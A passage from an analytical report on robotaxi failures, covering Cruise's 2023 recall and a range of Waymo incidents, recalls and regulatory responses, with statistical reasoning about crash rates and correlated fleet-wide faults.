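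Collecting more driving logs would have been a slow way to fix the problem. Cruise estimated that its collision subsystem could be involved in a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, recording 100 examples would take between one billion and ten billion miles, and someone could be badly injured in each crash. Cruise instead updated the subsystem's software and said that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. The recall covered 950 units. By the time of the filing, Cruise had installed the update on its supervised test fleet, and it promised to update its driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road.

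This evidence comes mostly from the company's side. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as the facts allow. He also notes that Exponent changes its standard of comparison within its analysis, sometimes comparing the car's reactions with those of an excellent robot and at other times with those of a reasonable human or a system still learning to cope. According to the recall report, the Nissan threw the woman onto the ground, but remote staff described seeing her on the robotaxi's bonnet.

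California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its stated reasons included that Cruise had not told officials about the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. The suspension was therefore partly a judgement on Cruise's honesty, which makes it poor evidence about the software. NHTSA's separate inquiry is more relevant to the driving, because it examined whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It followed two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

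### Phoenix, December 2023

The third case caused far less harm but is more informative about learned driving. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt. Shepardson (2024), in *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error*, quotes the company's statement that the tow truck was "improperly traveling straight" in a shared turning lane.

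Waymo said its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. By this account, the failure was in prediction, since the software must have detected the pickup to forecast its motion.

Almost every vehicle in a driving log moves in the direction its bonnet points, apart from brief spells of reversing, so a network trained on logs could easily learn to rely on orientation to predict where a vehicle will go. A pickup on a tow hook, however, moves wherever the tow truck pulls it. If the network relied too much on orientation, it would keep predicting that the pickup would turn away or drive off, even as it followed the truck. This explanation goes beyond what Waymo has said, but it fits the company's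 wording. If it is correct, the Phoenix case resembles the sticker attacks in that a cue that works in the logs failed on the street, although nobody was trying to fool the car.

People don't usually make this mistake, because they understand that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck takes it. But a human driver might also have hit the pickup if the tow truck was moving unpredictably in the wrong lane. The published accounts don't include the speeds or distances needed to judge this.

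More logs might have helped here, unlike in Tempe. Vehicles on tow hooks are unusual but not extremely rare, and a network could learn from enough examples that they follow the truck. Engineers could search the logs for tow trucks, simulate them, or write a rule that treats the truck and the towed vehicle as one object. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, which suggests a quicker remedy than a large new programme of data collection. The public filings don't show which remedy it chose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* has "NR" in the field for the cause, and NHTSA (2024) describes the remedy only as a software update.

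Waymo (2024) says it told the police about the collisions on the day they happened and NHTSA four days later. It filed the recall in February 2024 after several conversations with NHTSA. Waymo had already updated all 444 vehicles, so the recall mainly put the fault on the public record.

The second collision caused only minor damage, but it matters because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same scene. If one human driver misjudges a strange vehicle, the next may still judge it correctly. The second Waymo car's software had not been corrected in the few minutes since the first collision. Unlike a human driver, who learns only for themselves, Waymo could install a fix on every car in the fleet once it had one.

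### From one crash to a rate

If a fleet has one crash of a certain kind in n miles, and such crashes occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that distance runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. The upper figure is about 220 times the lower one, so a single crash leaves the rate almost unknown. The two collisions in Phoenix wouldn't narrow the range much, because they involved the same pickup and the same software, so they were far from independent.

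Even this calculation is too generous when investigators choose a case because it ended badly. Harmless cases, such as when the labels flickered but the pedestrian had already reached the kerb, don't get long reports. To estimate how often a fault occurs, engineers have to search ordinary logs for these cases too, or recreate them in simulation. Cruise spent about three weeks doing both for its collision subsystem, and its estimate still spanned a tenfold range. By the rule of three, checking through road driving alone that a fix had brought the rate below one in 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without such a crash.

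A fleet's earlier crashes may also give little warning of the next kind of crash. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, mostly from behind, and the test car never hit a pedestrian. Someone judging the software by these incidents would have worried about other drivers' braking and missed a routine, running on every trip, that erased a pedestrian's path.

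## Fleet failures at school buses, floods and dark traffic lights

A fleet's records can show that a fault recurs and that many cars fail in the same way at the same time, which the investigation of a single crash cannot. The most complete public records of this kind concern Waymo, whose cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, stalled during a power cut and driven into floodwater.

### How the school bus violations came to light

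When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm. Passing the bus while the arm is out is illegal in every state. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around one of these buses. MPR News (2025) reports that NHTSA responded by opening an investigation on 17 October. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, 2025).

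The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. The district's bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week.

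The cars made different mistakes. In the videos that NewsNation describes, some cars drove past the first of a bus's two stop arms and stopped beside the bus. Others stopped properly, then drove around the bus seconds later. On 14 November, a car waited for a student to cross in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, saying its software updates had already improved the cars' behaviour.

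### Why stopped cars set off again

In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that move a car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicts other road users' intentions. With this release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to clear the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

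In these cases, the car perceived enough to slow down or stop. The error began in prediction, and the planner then prioritized clearing the way over staying put. Waymo's fix reversed that priority at school buses. A learned part probably failed, since Waymo's prediction networks are learned, but the company doesn't say whether engineers had written the priority as a rule, or whether the fix involved retraining a network or changing ordinary code.

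More driving logs would not obviously have fixed the problem, because school buses are common and Waymo says the features for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before the August release. An update meant to improve something else had apparently removed an ability the system already had. Changing one part of a driving system can disrupt another part that depends on its output, whereas a person who gets better at predicting cyclists doesn't usually forget how to behave at a school bus.

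This fault can't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) dates the start of Austin's recordings to 19 August, about a month before Waymo deployed the new release widely. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May, though Reuters gives six. So at least some of the cars' trouble with school buses seems to predate the recalled software.

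### A wrong answer from remote assistance

A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

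The car sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four human-driven vehicles passed the bus. After a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No", the Waymo car also drove past the bus, followed by another human driver, and nobody crashed.

The human operator gave the wrong answer, but the software also contributed to the failure. The software sent the operator a query because it could not reliably tell whether the signals were active, then acted on the reply while the stop arms were still in view. Waymo says its software can reject a path suggested by remote staff, but here the perception system's confidence was evidently too low for the software to reject a false statement about the scene. Sending uncertain cases to a person helps only if the person answers more reliably than the software would.

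A test a few weeks earlier also suggests the software had trouble recognising the signals. In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Waymo later said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the violations continued afterwards. He also says the cars treated a school bus like an ordinary stop sign, where a driver can stop briefly and then go.

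The NTSB published preliminary findings on 3 March 2026 and had not yet determined a probable cause. It was also still investigating the district's other reports, including one of a violation on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

### Whether the software fix worked

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. The letter gave the district false reassurance, because Waymo installed the updates gradually between 5 and 17 November. The last of the five violations was on 14 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software, and the violations don't show that the fix failed.

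Later violations are stronger evidence because they happened after Waymo had updated every car. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists four, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The remote assistant's wrong answer helps explain the January violation, but the causes of the December ones are not public.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based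 on the agency's filing.

Without the totals and dates, we can't conclude that the fix had no effect just because most incidents came after it. Suppose a fleet passed two stopped school buses a week in the 13 weeks before a fix, and one a week in the 30 school weeks after it. It would have 26 incidents before and 30 after, even though the rate had halved. But a complete fix should have ended the incidents caused by the fault, so NHTSA still needs to establish what caused the later ones.

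Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car usually gets a citation only if the bus has a camera. Even in Austin, where all the buses have cameras, nobody noticed the problem until the district reviewed the recordings.

### Ticketed drivers and a ticketed fleet

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, concluded that "The Waymos were not learning" (Texas Tribune, 2026). He told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Waymo had 24 violations by then.

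The 98% figure is weak evidence that tickets teach people to stop, because most drivers would not get a second ticket anyway. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion column, reports 8,000 violations in Austin between mid-August and 10 February, in an area with 2.1 million vehicles. That is one violation for every 263 vehicles, or 0.38%. If 2% of ticketed people got another ticket, they were roughly five times as likely to get one as the average vehicle owner.

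Tickets may still reduce violations. People who get one probably drive near school buses more often than average, or care less about the law, and they might have broken it even more often without the fine. To measure the effect, the district would have to compare similar drivers with and without tickets, or compare the same drivers before and after a ticket by their violations per bus encountered.

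Pickford's comparison also counts repeat offences in a way that is unfair to Waymo. The district sends tickets to a vehicle's registered owner. Waymo owned just over 100 cars in Austin, according to the column, so after its first ticket, a violation by any of those cars counted as a repeat. A taxi company with 100 human drivers would also look like a repeat offender if the district treated it as one person.

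The column instead compares violations per vehicle. Waymo had 25 violations by 10 February, about one for every four cars, which the column calculates as 65 times the rate for ordinary vehicles. But a robotaxi may drive for most of the day in areas with many school buses, while many of the 2.1 million other vehicles rarely pass one. If a robotaxi met 20 times as many stopped school buses as the average vehicle, its violation rate per encounter would be about 3 times as high, not 65. Neither Waymo nor the district has published the encounter counts needed for a proper comparison.

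Pickford does have a point about learning, because Waymo can correct every car at once. The public can reasonably expect its fleet to stop repeating a known mistake sooner than thousands of separate drivers would. In Phoenix, Waymo began installing a fix nine days after its cars hit the towed pickup. But in Austin, its cars were still passing school buses in January, almost four months after the first incident that Waymo traced to the August release.

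### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for an answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission in a filing that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals in the first hours after noon, but that at about 5 pm they began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and staff took longer to reply. Some cars stood still at junctions, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text the mayor sent to Waymo's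 co-chief executive at 5:46, telling her that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cars stopped in intersections. That is about 4% of Waymo's stops, so the 63 may instead be the cars that people had to retrieve, some of which had parked out of traffic.

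The cars also got through most of the dark junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software was able to handle them. The trouble came from a cautious policy of asking for confirmation, which Waymo had adopted when its fleet was smaller, and from the limited number of people available to answer. The blackout is weak evidence about how learned driving generalises, although software with more reliable estimates of its own perception's accuracy would have needed to ask less often.

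CBS News blames lost mobile connections instead. Some cars may have lost contact, but that can't explain the surge in requests Waymo describes, because a car needs a connection to send one. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge began at about 5 pm. The sun sets at about that time in San Francisco in late December, so the unlit signals may have become harder to see.

### Why remote help ran out

Waymo's roughly 70 remote staff can be enough when cars ask for help independently of one another. Suppose each request takes a minute to answer and each of 2,500 cars asks once an hour on average. The staff can handle 4,200 requests an hour, so they are busy about 60% of the time. Random variation hardly matters, because the hourly total would typically differ from 2,500 by only about 50 (the square root of 2,500).

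Suppose 800 of those cars are in a blackout, where each asks for confirmation after every six minutes of driving. The other 1,700 cars still need 1,700 answers an hour, which leaves 2,500 for the cars in the blackout, or one per car about every 19 minutes. Each car therefore drives for six minutes and then waits at a junction for about 13.

The real number of requests is not public, but the example shows why a common cause is so damaging. The same event makes many cars request help at once, and staff helping one car are unavailable to the rest. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for backup remote staff in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Without a queue, each car in the blackout would request help every seven minutes, after six minutes of driving and one minute of waiting for an answer. Preventing the queue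 would therefore take about 143 people, roughly twice the usual number, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Reducing the number of requests from the cars is cheaper than answering more of them. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. These changes address failed signals specifically. In the same article, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, which might block roads and cut communications as well as power.

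Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car's request separately could send an answer to a car that has no room to move.

Waymo's cars got stuck in large numbers again on 4 July 2026, in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at about a dozen and attributes the problem to crowds and unexpected road closures as well as traffic. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so the incident is weaker evidence about the software than the blackout is. It still shows that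 many cars in a fleet can fail together when the traffic lights are working, because they have gone to the same event.

### Flooded roads

In early May 2026, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because a software defect had caused some of them to drive into flooded roads. The only detailed description of the defect is in *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), from the news aggregator HeadTopics. In late April, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed down, but still drove into it.

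If this account is right, the perception system detected the hazard, but the planner only slowed the car. That is sensible for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still stall or float away. The available reports don't show whether this response was learned or written as a rule.

Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio and temporarily removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas while it worked on the software. Removing roads narrows the operational design domain but does not improve how the car handles floodwater, and it works only if Waymo knows in advance which roads will flood. By 22 May, the company had paused its service in Atlanta too, after a car stopped in floodwater there, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). That month it also stopped freeway trips, partly because of problems at construction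 zones.

Pausing the service is a crude but effective defence against a fault that the whole fleet shares. Flash floods start suddenly, though, and a company that waits until a car enters the water is too late to prevent the first failure. It could instead pause when forecasters issue a flood warning, but it would then often cancel trips on days when the roads stayed dry.

### How shared faults affect the statistics

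Suppose each of N cars has a probability p of getting stuck on a given evening. The average number of stuck cars is Np, whether or not the failures are related. If ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 800 cars and a 1% chance of failure, an average of 8 get stuck. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so the number rarely goes much above 15. If the correlation between any two cars' failures is only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 25. Most evenings would then have fewer than 8 stuck cars, but a few would have dozens. Two fleets with the same average failure rate could therefore strain a city's emergency services very differently.

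Correlation also reduces how much we can learn from a fleet's record. The term in square brackets is about 81 in this example, so watching 800 cars for one evening gives about as much information on the failure rate as watching 10 unrelated cars. A month with no blackout or flood gives little assurance about the next month, however many miles the fleet drives.

These records all come from Waymo. When California's utilities commission asked whether other companies' cars had also stalled in the blackout, Waymo answered only for its own fleet. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon's Zoox or Baidu's Apollo Go, a large Chinese robotaxi service, has had similar correlated failures. The conditions for them are not unique to Waymo, since Smith says he has seen inadequate handling of excess requests for remote help in the wider industry.

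### Edge cases and the missing count of successes

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September school bus incident an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta video partly supports her, because a car leaving a driveway blocked by a bus is in an unusual position. The Austin violations are harder to call edge cases, because school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day and the fault behind the recall affected cars that had already stopped for them.

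Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, makes a better argument in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He says the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", had no collisions in the incidents under investigation and are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers set a low standard, as shown by the five who passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

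A fleet can have a high success rate and still commit repeated violations. If it meets 3,000 school buses a week and handles 99.9% of them correctly, it makes three mistakes a week, or more than a hundred in a school year. But Waymo doesn't say what it counts as an encounter. If only a tenth of those 3,000 buses had their stop arms out, the same three mistakes would mean a 1% failure rate for buses with their stop arms out.

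Fleet records are therefore good evidence that a fault recurs and that many cars share it, but calculating its rate also requires a count of the encounters that went well. Bus cameras recorded most of the known violations, while only Waymo can count the successes. Each software update can also change the rate, which is why Koopman warns in Baron's article that past safety statistics don't necessarily predict future ones. To show whether a fix had worked, Waymo would need to publish, for each software version, how many times its cars met a bus with its stop arm out and how many times they passed it.

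Waymo has released such figures under pressure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that on 9 January a Waymo representative refused to tell the utilities commission how many cars had stalled in the blackout, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, the company voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

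## Failures at freeway work zones and police-directed traffic

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway work zones, and the company changed the software in June. The closures that the cars encountered in the autumn were a test of the fix, because Waymo's engineers could not have studied them when they wrote the update. If the fix generalised, the cars should have stayed out of those closures too.

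### A year on the freeway

Waymo announced driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). Waymo added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. The spring and summer dates in the table come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Most of the November dates come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

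| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Waymo starts returning cars to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
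| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars drive in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | News of a nationwide freeway pause by Waymo |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all the cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo's safety committee imposed the May restriction after "these and other events", so the 13 spring incidents are a minimum. Waymo seems to have returned to freeways gradually. It says the return began on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) did not report it until 29 July.

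Passenger Elliot Slade described his ride in May in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car "sped up". His memory is weaker evidence than a vehicle log, but it fits Waymo's admission that its cars could drive through these zones at speed.

### Two ways into a closed lane

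In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could have routed its cars around them without relying on the cameras. A learned perception network probably failed, but so did the company's process for tracking roadworks, which isn't learned.

In the Bay Area, Waymo's cars drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

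A simple planner shows how the two could produce the same manoeuvre. Suppose it gives each path an expected cost and takes the cheapest. Staying in lane near a hazard costs H. Moving into the next lane costs p × C, where p is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed and C is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. The car moves over whenever

pC < H

With H = 10 and C = 100, the car enters the closed lane if it estimates the chance of a closure at below 10%, which is a failure of recognition. If C is 8 instead, the car enters even when it is certain that the lane is closed, so the fault lies in its priorities. Waymo's real planner is far more complicated. Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank, and the filing doesn't show whether engineers wrote the planner's priorities or a network learned them.

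The June update addressed both reasons. It made the cars better at recognizing work zones, gave work zones more priority over other hazards, and slowed the cars whenever they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and give more remote assistance to cars that entered them.

In the simple planner, multiplying C by ten would lower the threshold for entering from 10% to 1%. That would help at many closures, but not at one so unfamiliar that p stays near zero. The car wouldn't slow down there either, because p would be too low to trigger it. A very large C might also make the car brake hard on a fast road for a few cones left beside an open lane.

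Koopman blames the way Waymo's software learns. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, he thinks the cars have had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since Waymo moved to end-to-end AI. On this account, a system that learns from examples goes wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. That is plausible for the cones, because a car can usually drive through a gap that is wide enough. But Koopman is judging from outside the company, and Waymo had no driverless freeway service before November 2025 with which to compare its older software.

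Waymo's Thirumalai makes a similar criticism of the company's rivals, telling Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo's separate validation layer is supposed to catch such errors, but it did not keep these cars out of the closed lanes, perhaps because it relied on the same mistaken information about the road.

### Why freeways are hard

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) describes experts wondering why freeways now seem to be the hardest part of self-driving. Many people had expected them to be the easy part, because they have no junctions or traffic lights and few pedestrians.

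Clubic points to speed as the explanation. In a confusing scene on a city street, a car can often just brake. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times as far to stop as one at 25 mph. Remote assistance is also less useful at freeway speeds. If staff take ten seconds to answer a query, a car at 25 mph travels about 110 metres. At 65 mph it travels about 290 metres, which could take it well into a work zone.

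Higher speeds make the same error more dangerous on a freeway and harder to correct in time, but they don't explain why the cars failed to recognise a ramp closure sign.

### Whether the fix generalised

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the November filings, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, plus the three on 9 November. Clubic also gives a total of 11. Waymo says none caused a collision or injury.

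The list therefore includes 13 incidents in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. If the cars drove equally far on freeways in both periods, and the incidents were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would run from about a third to about two. That range is consistent with the fix having prevented anywhere from none to about two-thirds of the incidents.

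Neither assumption is safe. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage, and if it doubled by the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. The incidents came in clusters, with seven on one day in May. Because the cars share their software, the number of different closures matters more than the number of cars. Each period begins either with an incident or on a date Waymo chose for its filing, and neither represents Waymo's whole time on freeways.

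The record does show that the fix was incomplete, and that two smaller measures also failed to solve the problem completely. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures, but the seven entries in the Bay Area came a month later. On 6 November, according to Clubic, Waymo adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce this risk, and three more cars drove in closed lanes three days later.

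It is harder to tell whether the November fault is the same as the June one. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Reuters reports Waymo's explanation that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. This explanation describes the same outcome as in June but gives no cause. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, treats the autumn entries as a recurrence despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions.

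The network may still have been failing to recognise closures laid out differently from those in the spring, which would be a failure to generalise. Or a later software release may have introduced a new error, as the August 2025 release did at school buses. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including cars with Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover. If those cars also drove into closed lanes, two generations of the system share the weakness, but a recall can include vehicles that have never shown the fault.

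### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The incident of 6 November involved police cars rather than cones. Hogan describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more California Highway Patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and the traffic behind them slows down. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Sometimes the police only want to slow drivers before they reach an accident hidden by a bend.

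Traffic breaks are a good example of an unfamiliar situation because many drivers have never encountered one and no sign tells them what to do. Hogan, who had moved to California, was confused by his first. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car because he reasoned that an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably wanted drivers to stay back. He believes any other driver would do the same.

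This is one journalist's experience, and nobody seems to have counted how many people try to pass on their first encounter. Clubic notes that a human driver could lose their licence for it. Newcomers can also see the cars around them slowing. But Hogan's reasoning shows how a person can reach the right answer without an example, because he worked out what the officer wanted from the officer's behaviour.

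The Waymo car tried to pass the patrol car. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. The published accounts don't include what the software detected. It may have missed the police lights, predicted that the patrol car would leave a lane free, or classed the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. Learning from driving logs could make the last mistake more likely, because a police car with its lights on is usually at the roadside or driving fast, and other drivers are right to pass it carefully.

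The June update improved how Waymo's cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a work zone. A traffic break usually happens on open road before any work zone comes into view, so the improvement might never have taken effect. If so, Waymo had limited a generally useful behavior, following the police car, to work zones because that was where its cars had needed it.

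### An officer hidden by passing traffic

The other November recall concerns intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May in which a Waymo car first stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

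The car at first perceived the officer's gesture, interpreted it correctly and obeyed it, but its memory of the instruction apparently failed. A signal to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, whether or not the driver can still see the officer. Three of the four production cars in Wang's tests kept responding to a hidden stop sign for up to a minute, but a sign, unlike an officer's instruction, has a fixed place on a map.

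The cause isn't public, so it is unclear whether a learned component failed. The research networks in Waymo's scaling study received only five seconds of each scene. If the network in the car had a similarly short window, an officer who stayed hidden for longer would have dropped out of its input, and training it on more logs would not have helped. A longer window might have helped if the logs contained enough examples of officers disappearing behind lorries.

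A human driver would very likely have remembered the officer but might still have crashed, because impatient people also creep forward.

Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. After its cars hit the towed pickup in Phoenix, Waymo had begun installing that fix within nine days. The longer delay may mean this problem was harder, although Waymo was also discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

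### Eight recalls

News reports disagree on how many times Waymo has recalled its software. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* calls the December 2025 school bus recall the fourth in two years, and Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, counts the June 2026 recall as the sixth. Hogan treats the two November recalls as one, but NHTSA numbered them separately, which brings the total to eight. The recalls involved towed vehicles, utility poles, roadway barriers (1,212 vehicles; NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025), school buses, flooded lanes, freeway work zones, closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

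The recall descriptions are more useful than the total number of recalls, which is a poor measure of safety because a company that reports small faults promptly will have more recalls than one that doesn't. In the flood filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that on faster roads a car might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down but not stop. At school buses, cars that had already stopped drove on to avoid delaying the bus. In the Bay Area, some cars may have recognised the work zone and still entered it to avoid something else.

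In all three cases, the software could detect the important object but still give it too little weight. Better object recognition alone wouldn't fix that. Waymo's remedies for the school buses and the work zones changed the priority for those kinds of scenes, so it's unclear how the cars will rank hazards in other kinds. Hogan expects the company to work through such situations "recall by recall".

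### The argument over "edge cases"

On 8 July 2026, between the two freeway pauses, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that is inadequate even though nothing in it has broken.

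Morrison named no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest fleet in the country. He also gave no counts, so the letter is evidence of the regulator's judgement but not of how often incidents occur.

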